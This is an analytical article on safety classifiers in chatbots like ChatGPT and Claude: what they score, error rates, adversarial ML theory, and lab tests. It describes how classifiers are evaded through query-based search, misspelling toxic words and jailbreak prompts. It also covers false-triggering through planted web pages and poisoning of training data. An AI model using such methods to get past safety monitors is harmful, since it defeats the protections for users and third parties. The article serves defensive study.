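# Adversarial evasion and poisoning of safety classifiers in consumer chatbots

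## What chatbot safety classifiers do and how they can be attacked

Consumer chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude use safety classifiers alongside the language model that writes the answers. These classifiers are models that score a message or conversation for a defined risk, so that the system can block, reroute, warn or alert. An abuse classifier checks for harmful content or attempts to misuse the chatbot, such as a request for help with a weapon. A distress classifier checks for signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm, psychosis or other psychological risk in the user.

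Classifiers make mistakes on their own, but people can also cause them deliberately. Someone can alter an input so that a classifier misses it (evasion), provoke a flag on harmless input (false-triggering), or corrupt the data that the classifier learns from (poisoning). Security researchers have attacked spam filters and malware detectors for two decades, and a chatbot's abuse classifiers closely resemble those systems. The comparison is less obvious for distress classifiers, because their labels and feedback come from other sources and the person typing usually isn't trying to defeat the classifier.

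### The path of one message

An input classifier scores a user's request before the chatbot writes anything. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers run on every request and cover memory, connected services, web search results and files as well as the typed message. Text the user never wrote can therefore trigger a flag. OpenAI stated in October 2025 that its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time.

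If the request passes, the chatbot starts to answer. The chatbot is itself a safeguard because its developer has trained it to decline some requests. For example, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm and to point to crisis resources instead (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). ChatGPT can do this without a separate classifier flagging the request.

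An output classifier then scores the answer, often while the chatbot is still writing it. Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* says that a classifier can stop a request before the chatbot writes anything or partway through, and advises discarding any partial answer. Some classifiers, such as those in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, score the answer together with the question because an answer can look harmless on its own.

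The last layer is review of an account's activity over time, since twenty odd messages would be significant where one might not be. OpenAI lists warnings, restricted access and termination among its enforcement actions, and considers the severity of a violation and any earlier violations when choosing between them.

### Scores, thresholds and what follows a flag

A classifier's raw output is usually a score, a number that rises with the estimated chance that the risk is present. The operator sets a threshold, and the system acts on scores above it. A lower threshold catches more risky messages but also flags more harmless ones.

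Many of these scores now come from guard models, which are language models trained to act as safety classifiers alongside the chatbot. *Gamma-Guard* (Lv, Zhao et al., 2025) traces their short history. Meta adapted Llama-2-7B, a general language model, into Llama Guard, which classifies both users' messages and the chatbot's answers. A later version, Llama Guard 3 Vision, handles images as well as text. The academic project WildGuard added a benchmark that covers 13 categories of risk. A guard model of this type assigns the text probabilities of being "safe" and "unsafe", and the probability of "unsafe" can serve as the score. Other classifiers are much smaller, down to a simple probe on the chatbot's internal activations.

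The right threshold depends on what happens after a classifier flags an exchange. In Anthropic's two-stage design, the first classifier uses little compute and can tolerate extra false alarms, since a flag only sends the exchange to a better classifier. A score can also be useful without a fixed threshold. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that OpenAI's classifier for images of child sexual abuse gives human reviewers a risk score that helps them decide what to look at first.

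The simplest consequence of a flag is refusal. A softer one is rerouting the request to another model. When Anthropic's cyber classifiers flag a request to Claude Opus 5, an older and less capable model may answer it. If so, the app tells the user and stays on the older model for the rest of the conversation. The Decoder's *ChatGPT quietly switches to a stricter language model* reports that in September 2025 OpenAI was testing a router that sent emotional messages to a stricter model, one message at a time, and that users could find out only by asking.

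The usual response to distress is a crisis banner with a helpline number. In more serious cases, OpenAI may also alert a linked parent or a contact whom an adult user has named in advance, after a staff member reviews the flag. Mint's *Think twice before typing!* reported that in 2025 OpenAI had human moderators review conversations containing threats to other people and might alert the police if a threat was imminent, but directed users with suicidal intent to helplines without involving the police.

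When ChatGPT detects a request for child sexual abuse material, it ends the conversation, hides it from a signed-in user's history and shows a warning, and OpenAI may suspend the account. Kumari gives the suspension as 24 hours, whereas Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* notes that OpenAI has not specified a standard period. The user can appeal, but filing an appeal does not restore access. Because a classifier's flag can lead to anything from an extra line on the screen to a lost account, its error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what follows a flag.

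### Counting the errors

Take an invented batch of 1,000 messages, of which 100 are truly risky.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

If a classifier screens 100 risky cases and 900 harmless ones, and flags 80 of the risky cases and 45 of the harmless ones, its false negative rate, the share of risky cases it misses, is 20 out of 100, or 20%. Its recall is one minus that rate, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are risky, is 80 out of 125, or 64%.

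The same 45 false alarms affect both the false positive rate and precision, but the two can leave different impressions because the first is a share of all harmless items and the second is a share of all flagged items. A 5% false positive rate sounds low, but a reviewer working through this batch would notice that more than a third of the flags are wrong.

Companies often publish figures that establish one of these measures but leave another unknown. OpenAI announced its image classifier on November 16, 2026, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* reports that in early testing it flagged 48% fewer images while detecting the same number of abusive ones. If the old system flagged 100 images, the new one would flag 52 with the same number of abusive images among them, so precision rises by a factor of 100/52, or about 1.9.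 That agrees with OpenAI's statement that a flagged image is now twice as likely to be abusive. Recall is the same as the old system's, but it can't be calculated from these figures because they leave out the abusive images that both systems missed. The figures also come from OpenAI's own evaluations.

### Classifier errors and chatbot errors

A harmful answer shows that the safeguards as a whole failed, but not necessarily that a classifier did. The product may have had no classifier for that risk, or the classifier may have given a high risk score and the product done too little in response. A classifier can also miss a dangerous request without anyone noticing, because the chatbot declines it anyway. Many published tests record only the final answer, so they measure the chatbot and its classifiers together.

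Developers who use Claude through its API can partly distinguish classifier blocks from refusals by the model itself, as an Anthropic billing guide does. Both return the same "refusal" status, and a category field names the classifier responsible, although Anthropic also documents refusals with no named category. Inspect, the evaluation tool of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), records a classifier's block as a content-filter stop and logs which model finally answered, according to AISI's *Fallbacks*. Testers who use a consumer app have much less information about what caused a refusal.

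A report from October 2026 shows why it is hard to judge a safety classifier from a chatbot's answers. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens, the version for users aged 13 to 17. In one test it wrote 390 mental health prompts, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them should trigger a crisis response. The chatbot gave a hotline number in 23% of those cases, compared with 33% for the version teenagers had used before, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. These percentages measure the chatbot's answers, and they would be the same even if a distress classifier had scored all 201 prompts correctly, unless its flags changed what the chatbot wrote.

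The group tested parental alerts separately, with conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on about a dozen accounts. Engadget reports that no alert arrived, while the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) reports "only a handful". This test comes closer to testing the classifier but doesn't isolate it, because OpenAI employees review every flag before a parent is alerted. A missing alert could reflect a low classifier score or a reviewer's judgement. OpenAI says the testers may also have finished before the parental controls were fully active, which can take a few hours after a parent links an account. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without OpenAI's logs.

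### Evasion, false-triggering and poisoning

The vocabulary for deliberate attacks comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the statistical nature of learned systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of the field. The latest edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies an attack by the stage at which the attacker acts (training or deployment), the attacker's goal, and what the attacker can control and knows. An attack is white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, gray-box if they have partial knowledge, and black-box if they have little or none, though they may still be able to send queries and observe the results.

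Two of the goals in the taxonomy matter here. An integrity violation makes a system produce the predictions the attacker wants. An availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable use of the system.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the deployed classifier unchanged and alters the input until its score falls below the threshold, so that the classifier misses it. The altered input must still serve the attacker's purpose. Vassilev and colleagues point out that this is harder with text than with images, because words are discrete and the altered text has to keep its meaning. They also describe a case in which simple methods were enough. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones, made with simple edits such as cropping and blurring and without optimisation.

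A black-box attacker learns by sending queries. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000, though that figure comes from the general literature, not from chatbots. Companies can make repeated attempts expensive. Anthropic charges developers for some refusals issued before any output, expressly to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It does this only in categories where it measures few false positives.

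A jailbreak is an input designed to make a chatbot give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. It has to overcome the chatbot's training and also get past any classifier in the way. Evasion means only getting past the classifier, which an input can do without overcoming the training, and vice versa.

False-triggering also happens at deployment, but the attacker wants the classifier to flag something harmless. NIST's index of attacks has no separate entry for it. The taxonomy's definition of evasion includes it because the definition covers any change of classification to a class of the attacker's choice, so in much of the literature "evasion" means both kinds of attack. The distinction is useful for chatbots because the victim of false-triggering is usually someone other than the attacker. If a classifier also scores web pages and shared files, a stranger could in principle block a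 user's answer by writing a page that triggers it. In NIST's terms, the altered input is an integrity violation, though to the user who loses access it looks more like an availability breakdown.

Poisoning attacks interfere with training to build errors into the classifier. Availability poisoning makes a classifier less accurate overall, while targeted poisoning changes its results on a few chosen cases. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, so the attacker must influence both the training data and the later input. Poisoning can make a classifier miss harmful content or flag harmless content. In an early demonstration from 2008, researchers added spam messages full of ordinary words to a spam filter's training data. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and wrongly flagged more legitimate mail.

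Poisoning a classifier is easier for an attacker who can mislabel training examples. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies the examples but someone else labels them, as when malware authors submit files to a security service that does its own labelling. Systems that retrain on data from their own operation are exposed to this kind of attack, and Vassilev and colleagues give the example of attack detectors in industrial plants. Chatbots have feedback loops too. Anthropic invites users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards. This gives users some influence, but much less if a person checks the reports than if they enter the training data unread.

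### How abuse and distress classifiers differ

Abuse and distress classifiers have different likely attackers. The attacker of an abuse classifier is typically the user, who wants something that the chatbot should withhold. Hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons in the year to July 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Users in distress have no such aim, but some will still want to avoid detection, such as a teenager who doesn't want a parent alerted or an adult who dislikes the stricter model. A third party might want to provoke an alert about someone else.

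Missed detections by an abuse classifier mostly harm people outside the conversation, such as the potential victims of a weapon or fraud, while those by a distress classifier harm the user first.

False alarms from both kinds of classifier affect legitimate users, but in different ways. Anthropic acknowledges that benign security work and beneficial life-science work can trigger its classifiers, and executives at OpenAI reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse so often that they block health researchers. Users who are wrongly flagged in this way lose time or access. After a false distress flag, the user may get a colder answer, and some ChatGPT users called the 2025 rerouting patronising. If the flag leads to an alert, a parent or friend is told that the user may be at risk. OpenAI leaves the transcript out of these notifications and concedes that a notification "may not always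 reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

The label source, meaning whoever or whatever decides the correct answer for a training example, also differs between abuse and distress. For abuse, a company can write down what it forbids and have paid raters or another model apply the rules to a text. Anthropic generated synthetic training data for its Constitutional Classifiers from such a list. For distress, the label describes a person's state, and the text is only evidence of it. Clinicians can judge whether a message calls for a crisis response, as the three psychiatrists did for Common Sense Media, but the user may be better or worse off than the message suggests.

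## What theory predicts about attacks and rare events

Most of the theory about attacks on classifiers grew out of spam filtering, where the sender wants the filter to fail and almost anyone can tell whether a message is spam. But a user in distress may not want a safety classifier to fail, and people can't always tell from a message whether its writer is in distress.

### Classification as a game

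*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter is naive Bayes, a simple statistical model in which each word counts as a fixed amount of evidence for or against spam, and it flags a message when the total passes a threshold. The spammer gains if a message gets through but loses something with each change to it, since an advert edited too heavily no longer sells the product. The spammer's best strategy is to find the changes that bring the total below the threshold with the smallest loss, and to make them only if that loss is smaller than the gain.

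The attack works because the filter sums the evidence from each word, so a spammer can add innocent words to offset the incriminating ones without removing them. The filter also learned its weights from mail that nobody had altered in this way. Dalvi and colleagues proposed a filter that accounts for tampering by estimating, for each incoming message, how likely it is that a rational spammer produced it by disguising a different one.

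They tested both filters on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate emails. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages, and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. The tamper-aware filter missed 93 of the altered messages and flagged no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the tamper-aware one missed 164.

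That recovery depends on the defender having complete information about the spammer's costs, payoff and strategy. The spammer had also planned against the ordinary filter without knowing about the new one, so this was not an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Dalvi and colleagues also ran a repeated game in which the spammer learned an approximation of each new filter. The tamper-aware filter still beat the ordinary one in every round, but neither side settled on a fixed strategy. Words that spammers added began to look suspicious, so spammers dropped them, and the words then looked innocent again.

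The model leaves out false-triggering altogether, because its adversary can alter only malicious messages.

### The price of getting past a classifier

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, which they called unrealistic. Their attacker can only submit inputs and see whether the classifier flags them. The attacker starts with one flagged input and one unflagged input, and has a cost function that measures how much worse each input is for the attacker than the ideal one. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any unflagged input. The attacker succeeds by finding an unflagged input at or near that minimum with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

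They proved that this is possible for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as naive Bayes does. If the features are continuous quantities, the attacker can get as close to the minimum as desired. If they are yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, and every change counts equally, the attacker can find an input that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. In the yes-or-no case, working out whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method. The attacker can do without that knowledge because the attack needs only one good input, not a full copy of the classifier. Keeping a classifier's weights secret therefore protects it less than one might expect.

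Some classifiers resist evasion. Lowd and Meek describe one that passes only two inputs, and an attacker who knows the less useful input can find the more useful one only by luck or exhaustive search. No chatbot could use such a classifier, however, because it blocks nearly every input.

Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The median disguise took between 10 and 34 word changes, depending on the filter and the attacker's word list, and over half of the disguises were within 17% of the minimum number of changes. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, and the worst case needed almost 6.5 million. The attacker could not begin 16% of attempts against one filter and 28% against the other, because it could not find a first word whose presence changed the verdict.

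The most important assumption is that attackers can send queries without penalty or charge. A spammer can send thousands of messages to a test account, but a chatbot user who sends that many may lose the account or, on some of Anthropic's developer services, pay for the refusals. The figure of fewer than 1,000 queries in NIST's taxonomy suggests that newer methods depend less on this assumption. Lowd and Meek also assumed that the classifier stays fixed, and left open whether what an attacker learns still works after retraining.

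*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extended the result to a broader family of classifiers, roughly those in which one of the two classes forms a region without dents or holes. The neural networks behind guard models generally don't belong to this family. A linear probe is linear in the chatbot's internal activations, not in the user's words, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to it either.

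*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for attacking classifiers of inputs such as text, where many edits produce nonsense. The method represents the permitted edits as a network of paths, assigns each path a level of effort, and searches for the path of least effort to an input that the classifier gets wrong. When the attacker has full knowledge of the model, the search provably finds that path in some settings. The minimum effort also measures security, since a more secure classifier takes more effort to evade.

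### A taxonomy that includes false alarms and training data

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes, and *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) refined the scheme. Attacks on chatbot classifiers can be sorted along two of these axes. One is whether the attacker influences the training data. The other is the kind of damage. An integrity attack gets harmful input through, while an availability attack, in the 2010 version, usually blocks harmless input.

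| | Attacker influences training | Attacker does not influence training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful input gets through | Poisoning that causes misses | Evasion |
| Harmless input gets blocked | Poisoning that causes false alarms | False-triggering |

The third axis separates attacks on one chosen input from attacks on a broad class of inputs, which makes eight types. False-triggering counts as an availability attack here, although the altered input falls under integrity in NIST's definitions.

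In 2010 Barreno and colleagues found few published examples of availability attacks that do not interfere with training. They suspected that anyone who wanted to deny service had easier ways to do it. They outlined one such attack, in which an attacker sends hostile traffic that appears to come from a legitimate computer, so that the defence blocks that computer. A web page written to trigger a chatbot's classifier during someone else's conversation would work the same way.

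The 2006 paper cites a bound on poisoning that Kearns and Li proved in 1993. Suppose a learner aims for an error rate of at most ε, and an attacker has arbitrary control over some fraction of the training examples. In general, the attacker can prevent the learner from succeeding once that fraction reaches ε/(1+ε). For a target error of 5%, that is about 4.8% of the data. The bound describes the worst case, in which the attacker also controls the labels. It is of little use for estimating how much data an attacker needs to corrupt a few chosen cases, which has to be measured in poisoning experiments. The paper adds that continuous retraining may make poisoning easier, and that gradual attacks may be hard to notice.

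Barreno and colleagues assume that the learner can obtain the true labels, for instance by having people classify the training set by hand. In their model, the learner needs those labels to train the classifier and to work out how serious its errors are.

### When people adapt to the classifier

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies people who change their behaviour in response to a classifier. Spammers are an extreme case, but the paper focuses on ordinary ones, such as parents who fill the attic with unread books because a school's admissions model counts books in the home. It describes a game in which a player called Jury publishes a classifier and a player called Contestant then changes his features, at some loss to himself, if doing so earns a better label. Jury scores a point when the label matches what Contestant deserved before the change.

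Hardt and colleagues score acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so Contestant will move from rejection to acceptance whenever the move costs less than 2. The solution is simple when the cost is just the difference in price between two states, as it is with books. Jury sets the bar 2 units higher than she otherwise would, so that the people who can clear it for less than 2 are the ones she wanted to accept. Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal bar from labelled examples. For general costs, even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still lists finding the global optimum as intractable.

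The result assumes a Contestant who wants the favourable label, can see the classifier and responds as well as possible, but chatbot companies do not publish their classifiers. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) examined the case where people must guess the classifier and the designer assumes they guess right. Small differences between the real classifier and people's estimate of it can then increase the designer's error so much that the approach fails completely. Secrecy can therefore harm the defender too. Hardt and colleagues also argue that secrecy is not a robust defence, because outsiders can often learn a classifier from its decisions.

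*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that the model faces an opponent. Acting on a prediction can still change the outcome being predicted, as when a bank charges a risky borrower more interest and so makes default more likely. D(θ) denotes the data that arise while a model with parameters θ is in use. The model's performative risk is its average error on D(θ), and the model is performatively stable if retraining on D(θ) returns the same model.

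Their coin example shows that a stable model need not be the best one. The outcome of a toss depends on a known feature, with strength μ, and on the model's own prediction, with strength ε. If μ and ε are both 0.2, a modeller who ignores the feedback sets the parameter to 0.2. Retraining on the new outcomes moves it to 0.24, then 0.248, and it settles at μ/(1−ε), or 0.25. Performative risk is lowest at μ/(1−2ε), or about 0.33. Retraining never reaches that value, because each round fits the outcomes of the last model and ignores how the next one will change them.

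Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and if small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. If any condition fails, retraining may never converge. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, identifies the condition on changes in the data as the main difference between performative prediction and strategic classification, which specifies what people want. Performative prediction is therefore the more natural model for distress, because a helpline banner can change what a user types next whether or not the user meant to avoid the banner.

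The condition is still hard for a chatbot to meet. If slightly lowering a threshold starts triggering alerts to parents, teenagers might write very differently. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data, but a news story about those alerts could change users' behaviour overnight even if the classifier stayed the same.

### What a flag is worth when the risk is rare

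When a risk is rare, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even without an attacker. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the same share of one million users were at risk, that would be 1,500 people. A hypothetical classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 1,350 of them and 9,985 of the other 998,500 users, so only about 12% of its flags would be right.

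| | True flags | False flags | At-risk users missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 90%, false positive rate 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 150 | 11.9% |
| Recall halved to 45% | 675 | 9,985 | 825 | 6.3% |
| False positive rate doubled to 2% | 1,350 | 19,970 | 150 | 6.3% |

Halving recall and doubling the false positive rate lower precision by the same amount, because precision depends on the ratio of recall to the false positive rate and on how common the risk is, but they harm different people. Halving recall leaves another 675 at-risk users without whatever help a flag would have brought. Doubling the false positive rate gives another 9,985 users a banner, a colder answer or an alert that they did not need.

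An operator who watched only precision could not tell evasion from false-triggering. The number of flags would help, since it falls by 6% in the evasion case and rises by 88% in the false-triggering case. A 6% drop is easy to mistake for ordinary fluctuation, so evasion is harder to notice. If false-triggering produces more flags than reviewers can handle and the operator raises the threshold, the classifier will also miss more people who are at risk.

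Results from a balanced test set are a poor guide to precision in use. The hypothetical classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate reached 64% precision when one message in ten was risky. Among these million users, the same classifier would reach about 2%. At 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.14% for half of all flags to be correct. OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

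The example also scores each user only once. If a classifier scored every message with a 1% false positive rate and its errors were independent, it would flag about 39% of harmless users at least once over 50 messages each. Errors about the same person are probably correlated, which lowers the figure, but a per-message rate still can't be used as a per-user rate.

### The cases that nobody reviews

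Reviewers in this example would look at the 11,335 flagged users. They could measure precision accurately, but they would never see the 150 at-risk users among the 988,665 whom the classifier passed. This is the selective labels problem, in which the classifier's decisions determine which cases receive a correct label. If the classifier had missed 1,500 people instead of 150, the reviewed cases could look the same.

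Retraining makes the problem worse. Reviewed flags show which of the classifier's alarms were false but provide no information about the people it missed. If those people tend to express themselves indirectly, the next version may get better at detecting explicit messages but still miss indirect ones. If an operator instead treats every unflagged conversation as harmless, the missed users enter the training data with the wrong label, which has an effect similar to poisoning even without an attacker.

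Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game is a small example of this. Each new naive Bayes model learned from the current filter's labels, so any spam the filter missed was labelled as legitimate mail in the next round. The new models performed about as well as the filters that labelled their data, but a model that matches a filter's labels will also repeat its mistakes.

Evasion benefits from the same gap. When the classifier flags a failed attempt, a reviewer may turn it into a useful training example. A successful attempt raises no flag, so the method can keep working until someone learns of it another way.

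Reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations can reveal what a classifier misses, but missed cases are so rare that the sample must be very large. With 150 missed users among 988,665, a reviewer would find one in about every 6,600 and would need to check some 66,000 users to find ten. Reviewing conversations that scored just below the threshold takes less work, but it won't reveal users whose scores fell far below it. For abuse, a company can fill part of the gap by writing its own prohibited requests, since it can tell from the text that they are prohibited. This doesn't work for distress, because invented messages show only how their writers imagine distress sounds.

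### An opponent who gains from a miss

In Dalvi and colleagues' experiments, the spammer gained 20 points and the filter lost one point for every spam message that got through. Barreno and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that each loss to the defender is a similar gain to the attacker, although they say their arguments extend to other payoffs. The idea that the attacker gains when the defender loses roughly fits someone seeking weapons help. It fits less well for a teenager who hides suicidal thoughts so that no parent gets an alert, because the teenager succeeds in the short run but may be the person most harmed when the classifier misses them.

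Hardt and colleagues found zero-sum games unsuitable because both sides gain when a good college admits a good student. A correct distress flag can likewise serve both the user and the company. People who want to avoid a classifier don't necessarily have bad intent. For example, Kulynych and colleagues applied their evasion method to classifiers that infer which websites a person visits, and described the result as a privacy defence.

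Distress is also easier to hide than a prohibited request. Someone who wants a prohibited answer has to keep enough of the request intact to receive it, which sets a lower bound on the minimal adversarial cost. A user who wants to conceal distress can leave it out, so the classifier has nothing to score, but the user loses the chance to be understood. Making disguise harder is a sensible defence against the first person, but could lead the second to say nothing about their distress.

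Many distressed users whom a classifier misses will not have been trying to avoid detection. They may write indirectly, joke, or not recognise their own distress. Defences designed for the worst case can increase these ordinary errors, since Barreno and colleagues warn that making a classifier more robust to attack generally makes it less effective on average. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile for distress depends on how many of the missed users were evading detection, and a company that reviews only flagged conversations cannot count them.

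## Laboratory tests with altered inputs

Lowd and Meek's work predicts that an attacker can often get past a classifier just by querying it. Researchers can test this prediction in a laboratory by keeping a trained classifier fixed and changing its input text.

### Google's Perspective in 2017

Perspective, a tool from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, was an early target. It gives a comment a toxicity score between 0 and 100%, and its developers trained it on comments rated by panels of ten people. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack through a public demonstration page. The researchers could type a phrase and see its score, but had no access to the model or its training data.

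The researchers took nine toxic phrases from the site's own examples, which had toxicity scores between 79% and 91%. Small changes to the spelling of the abusive words cut the scores to between 2% and 20%, although a person could still read the insults. A change that worked on a word in one phrase was likely to work on the same word in another, so an attacker could collect changes and need fewer queries each time.

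The same phrases also produced false alarms when Hosseini and colleagues negated them. The negated phrases no longer insulted anyone, but their scores dropped by only 6 to 15 points and stayed between 65% and 84%. Both results suggest that the score depended heavily on particular words, which a changed spelling removed and a negation left in place. Because the test used only nine hand-picked phrases, it shows that such failures exist but not how common they were.

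Perspective also wrongly flagged comments that nobody had altered to fool it. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) traces one group of these errors to the training data, in which most comments that mentioned certain race, religion or gender terms were labeled toxic. The labels were mostly right in context, but the model learned to treat the terms themselves as a sign of toxicity.

These weaknesses persisted. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) still found "troubling shortcomings" after a 2022 update, and *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), which focuses on negation, reports no significant improvement since the 2017 attack.

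### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

Guard models are language models, so in principle they can use context that a word-by-word scorer would miss. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available guard models from developers including Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA and Alibaba. He left out commercial services such as Anthropic's classifiers because their terms restrict this kind of testing.

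The test used 1,445 prompts, 935 harmful and 510 harmless, in 21 attack categories. Most came from public collections, but 145 were new. Each guard model received each prompt once, with no follow-up messages.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3% (95% confidence interval 83.4% to 87.1%). It caught 82.0% of the harmful prompts and passed 91.2% of the harmless ones. WildGuard-7B scored 82.8% and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B scored 81.0%. The other seven scored between 38.0% and 62.4%, which is lower than the 65% a classifier would have scored by flagging every prompt, because 65% of the prompts in this set were harmful.

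All the models did worse on the new prompts. The table gives Young's accuracy figures for the nine models whose drops in accuracy he lists. The last two columns are estimates of how many harmful prompts each model caught. They are calculated from his totals, assuming that each model handles harmless prompts equally well in both sets.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Fall in points | Harmful caught, public (estimate) | Harmful caught, new (estimate) |
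|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 84% | 38% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 49% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 49% | 23% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 34% | 25% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
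| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 59% | 50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 50% | 49% |

The estimates matter because about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 7% of the new ones. A model that rarely flags anything gets most harmless prompts right, so it scores higher on the public set. This explains nearly all of the fall in score for LlamaGuard-3-8B, which caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set, but almost none of the fall for Qwen3Guard-8B, which went from catching nine in ten harmful prompts to three in ten.

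Young recommends judging guard models by how well they generalise. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B ranks first on that measure because its performance fell only slightly, but this is unimpressive given that it caught only half of the harmful prompts to begin with and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones.

In some errors, the guard model answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. Some of those answers contained the harmful material that the model should have flagged. When the guard model returns no verdict, the operator's software determines whether the request goes through.

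The instructions given to a guard model also affected its accuracy. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven sets of instructions, while Qwen3Guard-8B's varied by only one point. Young directly compared model sizes in two families, ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard-3, and in both the smaller model was more accurate.

### What the fall says about benchmark leakage

Benchmark leakage means that test prompts, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data, so the model can do well by remembering the answers. Young suggests leakage as one explanation for the fall but says he cannot prove it.

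Another plausible explanation for his results is that the new prompts were harder. Many prompts in the public JailbreakBench set state a harmful aim openly, while many of the new ones place it in a believable setting. Young acknowledges that writing the prompts himself may have biased them towards attacks he expected to succeed. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way.

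Leakage alone doesn't explain the public results very well either. Averaged over all ten models, the error rate was between 9% and 28% on JailbreakBench categories, but about 55% on two public collections of jailbreaks. If being public were enough to make prompts easy, those collections should have been easy too. A better test of leakage would use new prompts written in the same plain style as the public ones. A much higher error rate on the new prompts would be hard to attribute to style or difficulty.

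*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how a benchmark can mislead even when no prompts have leaked. Fomin combined 18 public datasets, 105,000 samples in all, and trained small classifiers on the internal activations of open language models. He measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

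A classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Both tests used prompts outside the training set, so the gap can be explained without assuming that the classifier memorized individual prompts.

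To explain the gap, Fomin proposes that a classifier can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt comes from. Each dataset has its own format and style, and most contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset often reveals the label. A separate classifier identified the source of a prompt with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin does not claim that these cues cause the gap, because removing the 14 he had identified barely changed the result. He also tried seven standard remedies, whose effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

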